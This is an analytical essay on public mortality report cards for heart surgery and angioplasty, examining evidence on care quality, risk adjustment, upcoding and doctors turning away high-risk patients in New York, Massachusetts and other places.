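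The 41 percent drop in the adjusted death rate depends heavily on how sick hospitals recorded their patients as being, because the raw death rate fell by only 21 percent. Together, these figures imply that the expected death rate rose by about a third in three years. Patients probably did get sicker, but if hospitals also began recording more of their patients' risk factors, the adjusted rate would have fallen even without better care. The real improvement was probably between 21 and 41 percent.

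Some of New York's improvement would have happened without report cards. Massachusetts had none in the early 1990s, yet *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues, 1997) reports that its raw death rate fell from 4.7 percent in 1990 to 3.5 percent in 1992 and 3.3 percent in 1994. After risk adjustment, the rate fell 42 percent over the four years, about as much as New York's did. However, Massachusetts started with a higher rate, so it had more room to improve.

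Peterson and colleagues found a larger advantage for New York, where deaths among Medicare bypass patients fell by 33 percent, compared with 19 percent nationwide. By that measure, New York's death rate ended up about 17 percent lower than if it had only kept pace with the country. Ghali and colleagues also looked at raw Medicare death rates and thought the trends were generally similar everywhere. So the report cards may have had a worthwhile effect or almost none, but they almost certainly didn't cause the whole 41 percent.

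Later programs give New York's defenders some support. *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* (Hannan and colleagues, 2003) compared regions between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey was the only one to start a program during those years, and the only one where risk-adjusted mortality fell significantly. In California, the raw death rate fell from 2.9 percent in 2003, when reporting began, to 2.2 percent in 2006, according to Shahian and colleagues. The predicted rate hardly changed, and the sickest patients gained most, which is evidence against the idea that surgeons had only switched to easier cases. However, the California study had no comparison state.

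Ontario offers a rare chance to separate the effect of measuring results from the effect of publishing them, because it gave hospitals their bypass surgery results in confidence from 1994 and made them public from 1999. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarizes evidence that risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days fell by 29 percent between the years with no reporting and the years with confidential reporting, and that in-hospital deaths fell faster than in the rest of Canada. There was no further fall once the results were public. Hospitals may already have made the easy improvements by then, but Ontario's experience suggests that much of the benefit can come without publication.

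Surgeons in northern New England also pooled their data to find out why patients were dying. They traced 80 percent of the variation between surgeons to hearts that pumped too weakly after the operation, according to Relias Media's *Cutting bypass variation, collaborative saves lives*. Most of the patients who died this way had hearts that pumped normally before surgery, so the group began to examine how surgical teams protected the heart muscle. They could not have learned where to look from a published death rate. The region tied with New York for the lowest bypass mortality in the country.

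### Few patients used the scores

In theory, report cards improve care by sending patients to better surgeons. New York's reports were accurate enough to help, but the well-rated hospitals and surgeons didn't gain market share. Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, checked how patients would have done if they had used the latest report available at the time. The risk-adjusted death rate was 1.58 percent for patients of the best-rated surgeons and 3.20 percent for patients of the worst-rated, according to MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share*.

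The cardiologists who refer patients for surgery mostly ignored the reports. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) reports a survey of New York cardiologists in 2011, 20 years after surgeons' names became public. Ninety-four percent knew about the report cards, but only 25 percent said the reports had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals, and 71 percent had not discussed them with any patients. Cardiologists had given similar answers in the 1990s.

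Shahian and colleagues report that 87 percent of cardiologists in Pennsylvania said the state's report card had little or no influence on where they sent patients. Yet 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for high-risk patients, and 63 percent of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on them. If those answers are right, the report card did the main harm associated with public scorecards and brought little of the benefit meant to justify it.

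Patients do respond to online ratings. Li, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, studied Pennsylvanians who had bypass surgery between 2008 and 2017. Surgeons with a high rating on Vitals, a website where patients review doctors, were more likely to attract patients, while a high report card score made no significant difference. Few surgeons had a high report card score, so the study could have missed a small effect. However, *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, which covered 614 heart surgeons in five states, found no correlation between surgeons' online ratings and their death rates.

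### Surgeons who stopped operating

Report cards could also improve care by driving out weak surgeons. Jha and Epstein found that 20 percent of surgeons in the worst-scoring quarter stopped doing bypass operations in New York after a report came out, compared with 5 percent of the rest. According to MDedge, the 31 surgeons who left had a median age of 61, so some may have been about to retire anyway. Of the 25 the researchers could trace, nine had retired, seven had moved to jobs without patients, and nine were still doing bypass surgery in other states. Ten of the 18 who answered questions about their decision said the report card had not influenced it.

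These departures can't explain much of the fall in deaths. One-fifth of the worst quarter is 5 percent of all surgeons. Suppose they did 5 percent of the state's operations and lost 3.2 percent of their patients, and the surgeons who replaced them lost 2.2 percent. The state's death rate would fall by 0.05 percentage points, or one death in every 2,000 operations. Several rounds of departures would add up, but New York's raw death rate had already fallen by 0.74 points by 1992, only a year after *Newsday* named the surgeons. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York* (Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, 1995) also found that risk-adjusted mortality fell in those years among surgeons at every level of experience, measured by number of operations.

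Some of the surgeons who left may have been unlucky rather than bad. In comments published by the Commonwealth Fund, Epstein said that identifying the wrong doctors as poor performers would be "extraordinarily disruptive".

### What happened at hospitals with bad scores

Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared New York hospitals with their own past rather than with hospitals in other states. Using monthly data from 1991 through 1999, they measured how a hospital's caseload and death rate changed after the state first reported that the hospital's death rate was significantly above average. They controlled for lasting differences between hospitals and for statewide changes from year to year.

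In the first year after a bad report, a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10 percent of an average hospital's caseload. All of the loss was among patients with below-average risk. The number of high-risk patients didn't change, so these hospitals don't seem to have responded by refusing difficult cases. The loss is better evidence than the surveys of cardiologists that people were reading the reports. But Cutler and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that surgeons who mostly did routine operations may have cut back or left.

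Risk-adjusted mortality at these hospitals fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first year after the bad report and stayed about that much lower for the next two years. That is a large improvement, since their average rate before the report was 3.82 percent. Hospitals that the state had praised neither gained patients nor improved.

But some of the improvement was probably luck. A hospital that has an unusually bad year will tend to do better later even if it changes nothing, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Subtracting 1.2 points from 3.82 leaves 2.62, close to the 2.55 average for all hospitals and years, which is where an ordinary hospital would end up after a run of bad luck. This is less of a problem because the state usually published its report two or three years after the bad results. Still, Cutler and colleagues compared each hospital's later record with an earlier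 one that included the bad years, and they didn't discuss regression to the mean.

One hospital's experience shows how a report card could improve care. The hospital already reviewed its deaths carefully, but its staff believed their death rate was high because their patients were unusually sick. The report card showed their patients were less sick than they had thought. The staff then studied their results in detail, changed how they worked, and lowered the hospital's risk-adjusted death rate. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) describes the case, which the hospital's own doctors had published in 1994.

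### Pride or profit?

That hospital may have improved because it feared losing patients, or because its doctors were unhappy to learn they were doing badly. Kolstad tried to separate these motives using Pennsylvania's first widely available report card, which came out in 1998 and covered operations from 1994 and 1995.

Kolstad's method relies on the fact that surgeons knew how many of their patients had died, but not how many an average surgeon would have lost. Suppose 3 percent of a surgeon's patients died in a state where the average was also 3 percent, so the surgeon might feel satisfied. If the report card then showed an expected death rate of only 2 percent for those patients, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate would be (3 / 2) × 3% = 4.5%. The gap of 1.5 points between the raw and adjusted rates would be new information to the surgeon. Kolstad sorted surgeons into five groups by the size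 and direction of this gap. The gap had little relation to whether surgeons later gained or lost patients, so if surgeons who got bad news improved more than surgeons who got no news, money was unlikely to be the reason.

To measure the effect of money, he built a statistical model of how patients chose surgeons, based on distance, the surgeon's results and other factors. He used it to predict how many patients each surgeon would have had with and without the report card. Surgeons who had more to gain or lose from patients' reactions had a stronger financial reason to improve.

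Financial incentives and pride both improved care, but pride had the larger effect. Kolstad estimated that the financial incentive reduced the state's risk-adjusted death rate by 0.12 percentage points, or 3.5 percent of its original level, while the response to news about performance reduced it by 0.45 points, or 13 percent.

Kolstad dealt with regression to the mean by controlling for each surgeon's earlier death rate. Without the control, surgeons who got the worst news improved by about 2.5 points more than those who got no news. With it, the difference was about 0.6 points. With the same control, a study of New York's hospitals might well have found a much smaller improvement too.

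He also checked whether surgeons improved their scores by choosing healthier patients. Pennsylvania collected data on some conditions, such as diabetes, but left them out of its risk formula, so a surgeon could have benefited from avoiding patients who had them. He found some signs of this, but these conditions had too little effect on mortality to explain the improvement. But the test only compares surgeons with one another, so it would miss a change if they had all become more selective at the same time.

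"Pride" is also an imprecise word for what Kolstad measured, because he counts every motive other than money. He cannot distinguish a surgeon who wanted to do better for patients from one who was embarrassed in front of colleagues. If wanting to do better for patients is the stronger motive, a private report would produce most of the improvement, as it seems to have done in Ontario. Kolstad suggests that publication may matter less than giving surgeons detailed clinical information about how they compare.

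### What the systematic reviews found

Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of public reporting, mostly from American hospitals. Fourteen found that it improved patients' outcomes or treatment, nine found no significant effect, three had mixed results, and one, by Dranove and colleagues, found harm. When the reviewers combined ten studies of mortality, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with public reporting (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 21 percent).

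The reviewers rated the evidence as low quality. Almost all the variation between the ten results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average may not describe any particular program. Six of the ten studies compared the same hospitals before and after reporting began, so their results may partly reflect general progress in medicine. The four that compared different hospitals at the same time found a reduction of 9 percent.

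The count of favorable studies also seems too high. It includes Ontario, where deaths didn't fall any further once the results were public. It also includes a study of a single New York hospital, but the figures given for that study are for the whole state. The combined estimate seems to use raw death counts in at least some cases. If so, part of the apparent benefit could come from surgeons turning away the sickest patients.

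The latest Cochrane review, *Impact of public release of performance data* (Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues, 2018), set stricter requirements and accepted only 12 studies, four of them randomized trials. It concluded that publishing performance data may make little or no difference to patients' choices or to what providers do, but may slightly improve some patient outcomes. The reviewers had low certainty in all these findings and called the evidence "inadequate to directly inform policy and practice". None of the accepted studies measured adverse effects, so the review couldn't determine whether there were any.

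Their search ended in June 2017. Leivaditis and colleagues, who looked at work published through January 2026, also described the improvements as modest, though they didn't formally assess the quality of the studies. A small average benefit seems more likely than none, at least in heart surgery, but nobody has shown that achieving it requires publishing results as well as measuring them.

### Was it always a loss when surgeons refused patients?

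Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who campaigned for hospitals to publish their results, raised the concern about refusals in 1913, before report cards existed. Shahian and colleagues quote his example of removing the stomach to treat cancer. Codman thought even a 50 percent death rate would be justified, because the patients would otherwise almost certainly die. But a surgeon who operated on ten such patients and saved five would have five deaths on record, while a surgeon who refused all ten would have none. Codman thought only surgeons with great skill and a secure reputation could risk taking these cases.

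Shahian and colleagues list two harms and two benefits that can follow when public reporting makes doctors wary of risk. Patients may miss treatment that would have helped them, and surgeons may stop trying new techniques. But doctors may also perform fewer futile operations, and the sickest patients may end up with better surgeons.

Doctors can find it very hard to tell at the time whether a procedure is futile or worthwhile. They may restart a patient's heart after a cardiac arrest without knowing whether the brain has suffered permanent damage. Angioplasty might then save the heart of someone who will never wake up, or it might give the patient many more years. If a cardiologist holds back because of a report card, some families will be spared an ordeal, but some patients who could have recovered will die. The patient's wishes also matter, and no registry records them well.

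Studies of New York's surgeons and teaching hospitals provide some evidence of better matching, as does data from California. After California's reports came out, hospitals with high death rates began operating on healthier patients, whose predicted risk was about 25 percent lower. Shahian and colleagues call this a benefit whether the hospitals refused sick patients or other doctors sent those patients elsewhere, but it is a benefit only if a better hospital then treated them. That probably happened in many cases, because the average risk of bypass patients across the state stayed the same.

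There is an argument that report cards stifle innovation, but hardly any data on whether they do. A new operation is often more dangerous at first because surgeons are still learning it. Suppose the standard operation kills 3 percent of patients, and a new one kills 4 percent of the first 100 patients but only 2 percent after that. The surgeons who try it first can expect one extra death on their records. If another 1,000 patients have the new operation later, ten fewer will die than with the standard one, but other surgeons will get most of the credit. A public score therefore gives each surgeon a reason to let someone else go first, even if a well-informed patient is willing to take the risk. Neither Shahian and colleagues nor Leivaditis and colleagues measure how often this happens. Researchers could check whether new operations spread more slowly in states with report cards, and whether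 the delay is longer for operations that the states score.

The four effects should leave different traces in data that cover every patient with the disease, including those who never have surgery.

| Effect of report cards | Operations on the sickest patients | Deaths among all the sickest patients, treated or not | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients miss treatment that would have helped | Fewer | More | Refused patients do worse than similar patients who had surgery |
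| Fewer futile operations | Fewer | No more than before | Refused patients do no worse than similar patients who had surgery |
| Better matching | About as many | Fewer | More of the sickest patients go to surgeons with good results |
| Less innovation | Fewer operations of new types | More than in places that adopted the new operations | New techniques spread later |

Several of these can happen at once and cancel out. If report cards lead surgeons to refuse ten patients whom an operation would have killed and ten whom it would have saved, total deaths won't change. To detect this, researchers would have to group patients by how much they stood to gain from treatment. They could ask outside surgeons to review the records of refused patients without knowing which surgeon refused them or what that surgeon's score was.

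A long study of Massachusetts lacked such data and could not establish why patients there did better than patients nationally. The state has required its 14 heart surgery programs to report bypass results since 2002, and the study found better results over 13 years, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Mandatory Public Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting Reporting Associated With Better Patient Outcomes* (2018). Shahian, who led the study, and his colleagues gave several possible explanations, which Medical Xpress (2018) lists. Public reporting may have improved care. Massachusetts also limits the number of heart surgery programs, so each one gets more practice, and most of the programs are at major hospitals or their affiliates. Surgeons may also have been avoiding high-risk patients.

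## Does risk adjustment remove the incentive to refuse?

Three large American studies found no sign that taking high-risk heart patients worsened a hospital's score after risk adjustment. Yet most New York cardiologists thought the adjustment would not protect them, and they treated more patients in shock after the state stopped counting those cases. So risk adjustment can be accurate on average and still leave doctors with a reason to turn patients away, or at least a fear that leads them to do so.

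### How the formula predicts deaths

The expected number of deaths usually comes from a logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each recorded risk factor is linked to death:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is a patient's probability of dying. Each x is a risk factor, such as the patient's age or whether the patient has diabetes (1 if yes, 0 if no). The b's are the weights that best fit the deaths on record. Each condition multiplies a patient's odds of dying by a fixed amount.

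Suppose a patient with no risk factors has a 1 percent chance of dying, or odds of 1 to 99. Heart failure doubles the odds, kidney failure triples them, and shock multiplies them by 20. A patient with both heart failure and kidney failure has odds of 6 to 99, a risk of 5.7 percent. The table adds up these invented risks for a surgeon with 200 patients.

| Patients | Predicted risk for each | Expected deaths |
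|---|---|---|
| 180 with no risk factors | 1.0% | 1.80 |
| 15 with heart failure and kidney failure | 5.7% | 0.86 |
| 5 in shock | 16.8% | 0.84 |
| All 200 | 1.75% on average | 3.50 |

If four of the 200 die, the observed-to-expected ratio is 4 / 3.5 = 1.14. The five patients in shock make up 2.5 percent of the caseload but 24 percent of the expected deaths, so the score depends heavily on how accurately the formula estimates their risk.

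Heart audits in England and Wales use regressions of this kind. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* applies them to 97,173 heart operations and 262,035 angioplasties between 2015 and 2018.

Among the patients used to fit a standard logistic regression, the predicted deaths add up to the actual deaths, both overall and among patients with each condition in the formula. If shock is one of those conditions, the formula can't underestimate the risk of those patients in shock as a group, but it can still be badly wrong about which of them are most likely to die.

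### Where the predictions go wrong

Dranove and colleagues pointed out that doctors know things about their patients that the data omit. For example, a registry may not record frailty, so a surgeon can improve the ratio by turning away a patient who is too frail to get out of a chair and operating on a sturdier one with the same diagnoses.

Very sick patients are also rare, which makes their risk hard to estimate. Massachusetts has a category in its angioplasty formula for patients who arrive in a coma, are still receiving CPR, or need a machine to support their circulation during the procedure. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that the state had only 96 such patients between 2005 and 2007 among those with shock or the most urgent type of heart attack. Being in the category multiplied a patient's odds of dying by about 27, but the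 95 percent confidence interval ran from 14.5 to 47.6. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 4.5 percent, that interval corresponds to a risk of 41 to 69 percent.

Some formulas leave out rare conditions so that hospitals don't have to record them. Shahian and colleagues note that a short formula can perform almost as well overall as a long one but still underestimate the risk for the few patients who have those conditions. A few such patients can change one doctor's score, especially over a short period.

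Upcoding by some surgeons gives the others a reason to refuse the sickest patients. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have kidney failure and a 15 percent risk of death, while everyone else has a 2 percent risk. If hospitals also record kidney failure in 30 patients whose kidneys are fine, the death rate among patients recorded as having it falls to about 5 percent. The next time the state fits the formula, the formula will predict a 5 percent risk for anyone recorded as having kidney failure. A surgeon who operates on a patient who really has it will then get credit for a third of the true risk.

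### New York's patients became sicker on paper

Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that New York hospitals reported far more risk factors in bypass patients soon after the state began collecting data. Shahian and colleagues give the figures:

| Risk factor | Share of patients in 1989 | Share in 1991 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% | 7 times |
| Congestive heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% | 4.5 times |
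| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% | 2.5 times |
| Unstable angina (chest pain that is getting worse or occurs at rest) | 14.9% | 21.8% | 1.5 times |
| Weakly pumping heart | 18.9% | 22.2% | 1.2 times |

Kidney failure can't plausibly have become seven times as common among bypass patients in two years, so most of that increase must have come from changes in recording. Green and Wintfeld suspected that some hospitals were exaggerating patients' risk factors (upcoding) to raise their expected deaths. Chassin and colleagues replied that the state had changed its definitions and that hospitals had recorded too few risk factors in 1989. They said the figures stabilized once the state had corrected this.

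Both explanations may be partly right, and either would help explain why New York's adjusted death rate fell about twice as much as its raw rate. Changes in recording could account for at most about half the fall in the adjusted rate, and less if some patients really were sicker.

The two explanations have different implications for surgeons' behavior. The formula was becoming fairer to surgeons who took sick patients if hospitals were correcting old omissions, but less fair if they were exaggerating.

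One way to check is to compare adjusted results with unadjusted ones. *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports both, and also adjusts for risk separately within each year, because upcoding could make patients seem sicker over time. Adjusting within each year stops a general rise in recorded risk from looking like better care, but it doesn't help an honest hospital whose competitors exaggerate their patients' risk.

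Audits can catch some of this. Shahian and colleagues report that New York found exaggerated risk factors and patients who had died but were missing from the data. Leaving out a death improves a score far more than adding a diagnosis, so auditors should compare the submitted cases with the hospital's own list of operations.

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which runs the national heart surgery registry, audits a tenth of the registry's participants each year and finds that 96 to 97 percent of the data are accurate. A comparison with Medicare bills found that the registry had 98 percent of the operations. Because about 2 percent of bypass patients die, the missing 2 percent of operations could in theory include most of the deaths, though there is no evidence that it did.

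### Doctors didn't trust the formula

In the Narins survey, 85 percent of cardiologists thought risk adjustment was too weak, and 88 percent thought doctors were upcoding or otherwise gaming the system, according to Shahian and colleagues. A doctor who believes this has good reason to distrust even a well-designed formula, because an honest record will look bad next to exaggerated ones. In a Pennsylvania survey, 79 percent of cardiologists and heart surgeons were concerned about inadequate risk adjustment.

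Some of the distrust comes from misunderstanding the arithmetic. In *Assessing Quality in Interventional Practice*, a cardiologist's case against current scoring, Klein (2024) argues that every death unfairly makes a doctor's ratio slightly worse, so a doctor who treats more high-risk patients will look steadily worse, however high those patients' expected mortality.

Doctors also get credit for the patients who live, which this argument overlooks. If the formula correctly gives a patient a 45 percent risk of death, a death adds one actual death and 0.45 expected deaths to the doctor's record, leaving the doctor 0.55 worse off. A survivor adds 0.45 expected deaths and no actual death, leaving the doctor 0.45 better off. Over many such patients, the gains and losses cancel out. Klein's stronger objection is that the formulas leave out some of the things doctors consider when deciding whether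 to treat someone.

### Do high-risk patients hurt a score?

Hannan and colleagues (1997) tested whether death rates were still higher for high-risk patients after risk adjustment. They used records of 44,918 bypass patients treated by 87 surgeons at 31 New York hospitals from 1990 to 1992, and classified the 3,281 patients with a predicted risk of at least 7.5 percent as high-risk. According to Shahian and colleagues, 15.88 percent of these patients died, compared with 1.96 percent of the others. After adjustment, the rates were almost the same, at 2.94 percent for high-risk patients and 3.02 percent for the rest.

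The researchers then scored each hospital twice, once on all its patients and once on only its low-risk patients. No hospital's score changed significantly. Half of the hospitals had a lower adjusted death rate with the high-risk patients included.

The close match between the two adjusted rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because New York fits its formula to the state's own patients, so the predictions should match actual deaths fairly well for any large group. Individual hospitals' scores are more informative. High-risk patients helped about as many hospitals as they hurt, which is fair, but a hospital could not count on being helped.

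Later studies used national data. Englum and colleagues studied 494,955 patients who had bypass surgery at 1,002 sites between 2008 and 2010, and divided the sites into five groups by their patients' average predicted risk of death. The average was 1.46 percent in the lowest group and 2.87 percent in the highest. Sites in the highest group had 20 percent fewer deaths than predicted, a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.80 (95 percent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.84). In the other four groups, the ratio did not differ significantly from 1.

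In *The impact of extreme-risk cases on hospitals' risk-adjusted percutaneous coronary intervention mortality*, Sherwood, Brennan and colleagues (2015) examined 624,286 angioplasties at 1,168 sites in 2010. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was 0.91 at the fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients and 1.10 at the fifth with the lowest-risk patients. The hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates were 1.25 and 1.51 percent, respectively.

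Both groups of researchers also asked how a year of exceptionally difficult cases would affect a hospital's scores. They combined each hospital's highest-risk patients from several years into one imaginary year, which Englum's group called the "nightmare year". The hospitals' scores did not get worse in either study, and in the angioplasty study the number of hospitals with unusual death rates did not rise.

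These studies are large and their results are consistent, so it is hard to argue that high-risk patients routinely ruin a hospital's score. If anything, the formulas slightly overestimated the risk of the sickest patients, which would favor the doctors who treated them. But many of the people who tested the formulas had also helped create them. Hannan helped develop New York's system, and Shahian's review relies on the bypass study, which he co-wrote.

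The results also don't show what would happen if a particular hospital took more high-risk patients. The hospitals that already take them may be better. Upcoding could also produce this pattern, as it could in Glance's study of New York surgeons.

### The patients who taught the formula

A bigger limitation is that these studies include only patients whom doctors agreed to treat. Suppose 100 patients in shock could have angioplasty. Half would have a 30 percent chance of dying and half a 60 percent chance. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but the data used in the formula don't distinguish them. If doctors accept only the safer half, the formula will be based on those patients and will put the risk for patients in shock at 30 percent. Predicted deaths will then match actual deaths, and researchers will find that these patients don't hurt anyone's score.

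A cardiologist who accepts one of the riskier patients is scored as if the risk were 30 percent when it is really 60 percent. So avoiding cases can make the formula look accurate, and a doctor who stops avoiding patients will get a worse score for it. The same would happen with AI if a state fitted its formula only to the systems that evaluators had been willing to approve.

This may have been a real problem in New York. In 2005, the last year in which the state's public angioplasty figures included patients in shock, 33.7 percent of those patients died. Shahian and colleagues report that the death rate rose to between 45 and 50 percent after the state excluded them, apparently because cardiologists were willing to treat sicker patients. If the formula's other variables didn't capture how much sicker they were, a cardiologist who had treated such patients in 2005 would have had about 1.3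 to 1.5 times as many deaths among them as predicted. Doctors may therefore have had more reason to fear a bad score from the patients they were refusing than from the ones they accepted.

### A fair formula can still be frightening

Even with perfect predictions, a doctor decides about one patient at a time. Suppose a cardiologist has had three deaths this year, compared with 2.5 expected, and a patient arrives with a 45 percent predicted risk of death.

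| What happens | Actual deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cardiologist doesn't do the angioplasty | 3 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| The patient has the angioplasty and lives | 3 | 2.95 | 1.02 |
| The patient has the angioplasty and dies | 4 | 2.95 | 1.36 |

If the formula is right, the average ratio after treatment is 1.17, slightly better than the ratio after refusing. Even if the true risk were 60 percent, the average would be only 1.22. So on average, the cardiologist has little to lose by treating the patient. But there is a 45 percent chance that the ratio will rise to 1.36, and a cardiologist worried about crossing the threshold for poor performance may care much more about that than about the average.

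A study of New York's angioplasty scores shows why averages don't settle whether risk adjustment removes the incentive to refuse for individuals. Hannan and colleagues compared scores that counted all patients in shock, none of them, or all except those in refractory shock, which persists despite treatment. The state used the third method at the time. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) reports that scores under the state's method had a correlation of 0.99 with the alternatives for doctors and 0.92 for hospitals. The number of doctors with unusually good or bad results was also similar.

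However, 10 to 15 percent of the doctors flagged by one rule were not flagged by another. Two cardiologists, Resnic and Majithia, wrote in an accompanying editorial that this should worry individual doctors. A rule that identifies about the same number of poor performers works about as well for the state, but it matters a great deal to a doctor whether he or she is one of them.

### New York stops counting patients in shock

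In 2006, New York began excluding patients in shock from its public angioplasty results, first as a trial and then permanently from 2008. If fear of a bad score had kept cardiologists from treating these patients, they should have treated more of them after the change.

According to Shahian and colleagues, 83 patients in refractory shock had angioplasty in New York in 2005. Over the next three years the number was 133, 146 and 138, on average 67 percent higher than in 2005, and by 2013 it had reached 236.

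The best-known study comparing New York with other states is McCabe and colleagues (2016). They used hospital records of 45,977 heart attack patients with shock from 2002 through 2012, of whom 11,298 were in New York and the rest in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New Jersey. They included every such patient, treated or not, so deaths among patients who were refused treatment were still counted.

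In New York, the share of patients who had angioplasty rose from 30.5 percent in 2002–2005 to 39.7 percent in 2006–2012. After adjustment, a patient's chance of having the procedure rose by 28 percent in New York and 9 percent in the other states, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016). The share of New York's patients who died in the hospital fell from 47.1 to 35.5 percent. The adjusted risk of death fell by 24 percent in New York and 9 percent in the other states.

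The new rule probably led cardiologists to treat more patients, but angioplasty alone can't explain such a large fall in deaths. The adjusted figures imply that if New York had changed only as much as the other states, it would have had roughly 33 angioplasties and 43 deaths per 100 patients. It had about 39 angioplasties and 36 deaths. The six additional angioplasties would each have had to save more than one life, on average, to account for the seven fewer deaths.

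Patients in New York may have started to get better care in other ways. Or hospitals may have begun to record shock in less sick patients, perhaps because the diagnosis now excluded patients from the cardiologist's score. These patients would have been more likely both to have angioplasty and to survive, so the figures would have improved even if nobody's treatment had changed.

Of all the patients in the study, 47.8 percent had angioplasty, which implies that the rate in the other states was at least 50 percent. New York's rate after the change was still about 10 percentage points lower.

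In *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016) compared patients in New York with similar patients in Michigan, which had no public reporting. They found that one gap between the two states had widened.

| Share of patients in shock who had | New York, 2002–2005 | New York, 2008–2011 | Michigan, 2002–2005 | Michigan, 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
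| Angioplasty | 31.1% | 40.7% | 41.2% | 57.8% |
| Angioplasty or bypass surgery | 43.1% | 56.3% | 51.2% | 68.0% |
| Any of these, or a test to look at the arteries | 59.7% | 73.8% | 64.4% | 78.6% |

The gap in angioplasty grew from 10 to 17 percentage points, while the gap in the last row stayed at about 5 points. In the later period, about 18 of every 100 New York patients had the test but neither treatment, compared with 11 in Michigan. So New York doctors examined the arteries nearly as often as Michigan doctors, but treated them less often.

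In both studies, treatment increased in New York but remained less common there than elsewhere. The studies differ on whether that gap narrowed. McCabe's group had many more patients, while Bangalore and colleagues used a national sample in which each of their 2,126 matched patients represented about five patients. The McCabe estimate is probably more reliable, but Bangalore and colleagues got similar results when they compared New York with New Jersey or California. The evidence that the exclusion caused the increase is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

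The gap may have persisted because the exclusion covered only some of the patients in shock. The hospital records in the McCabe study show about 1,000 heart attack patients with shock a year in New York. If about 40 percent had angioplasty, that's roughly 400 procedures a year, but the state excluded only about 140 patients a year in 2006–2008. By this rough estimate, about two-thirds of angioplasties on patients recorded by hospitals as in shock still counted toward a cardiologist's score.

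New York later also stopped counting some patients with brain damage after a cardiac arrest, but this had no visible effect. Before the change, heart attack patients with cardiac arrest were about 20 percent less likely to have angioplasty in New York than in other states, and the difference was about the same afterward. Perhaps doctors couldn't tell in time which patients would be excluded.

### Massachusetts tries a special category

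Massachusetts began by adding a risk factor instead of excluding patients. Shahian and colleagues report that after the state introduced public reporting in 2003, the share of angioplasties performed on patients in shock fell from 2.28 percent to 1.29 percent in 2005. Late that year, the state added a "compassionate use" category to its risk-adjustment formula for patients who were in a coma, were receiving CPR or needed a machine to support their circulation.

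Because of the category, a cardiologist could lose two out of three of these patients and still do about as well as predicted. In roughly the first two years, 69.8 percent of the 96 patients in the category died, compared with 4.5 percent of the other patients with shock or the most urgent type of heart attack. The 96 were only 1.7 percent of all patients with these conditions but accounted for more than a fifth of the deaths. Without the category, the formula would have counted many of those deaths as unexpected.

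By 2007, the share of angioplasties done on patients in shock had risen again to 1.7 percent, still well below its 2003 level. The increase is encouraging, but treatment for shock was also increasing in other states at the time. The share also doesn't measure how many patients cardiologists were still turning away.

In 2009, Massachusetts also excluded some patients completely. A hospital could label a patient "exceptional risk" if the patient faced an extreme risk that the formula did not include and angioplasty was the best or only hope of survival. An expert committee checked the records and accepted 7 of the 26 patients hospitals submitted that year. In the state's report for 2014, the acceptance rate was only 18 percent.

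The experts accepted a larger share of compassionate-use cases, 91 of 128 in 2009 and 78 percent in 2014. The definition probably helped, since people can usually agree on whether a patient was receiving CPR, while "best or only hope" is a matter of opinion. The many rejections show that an exclusion without an audit would have covered far more patients than the state intended. They don't prove that hospitals were cheating, because some may have misunderstood the rules or submitted a borderline case in the hope that it would be accepted.

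### The trouble with drawing a line

Any exclusion gives doctors a reason to care whether it covers a patient. When New York excluded only refractory shock, a patient whose shock persisted despite treatment didn't count, while one who improved a little before the procedure did. A cardiologist might have treated the first patient but hesitated over the second, who had a better chance of living. Shahian and colleagues report little increase in angioplasty for nonrefractory shock in the first three years, while the number of excluded patients grew quickly. That is consistent with doctors changing their behavior mainly toward patients who no longer counted.

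Relabeling could also account for part of this growth. If hospitals had only moved patients with milder shock into the excluded group, that group's death rate should have fallen, but it rose. But hospitals have the strongest reason to relabel patients who died, and doing so would raise the rate. The published totals are consistent with both relabeling and a real willingness to treat sicker people, so telling them apart requires reading the medical records.

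That's manageable when a state committee has 26 records to check. Shahian and colleagues think it would be much harder nationally, because local experts can meet regularly and see detailed records, while a national program would have to check records from hospitals all over the country.

Excluding patients also removes the public check on how well doctors treat them. A cardiologist could be careless with patients in refractory shock, or perform procedures that have no chance of helping, and the published score would not change. The exclusion is meant to prevent undertreatment, but it could therefore encourage doctors to overtreat. According to Healio, Resnic and Majithia wanted to leave all patients in shock out of the public reports but have the state keep collecting and reviewing every case.

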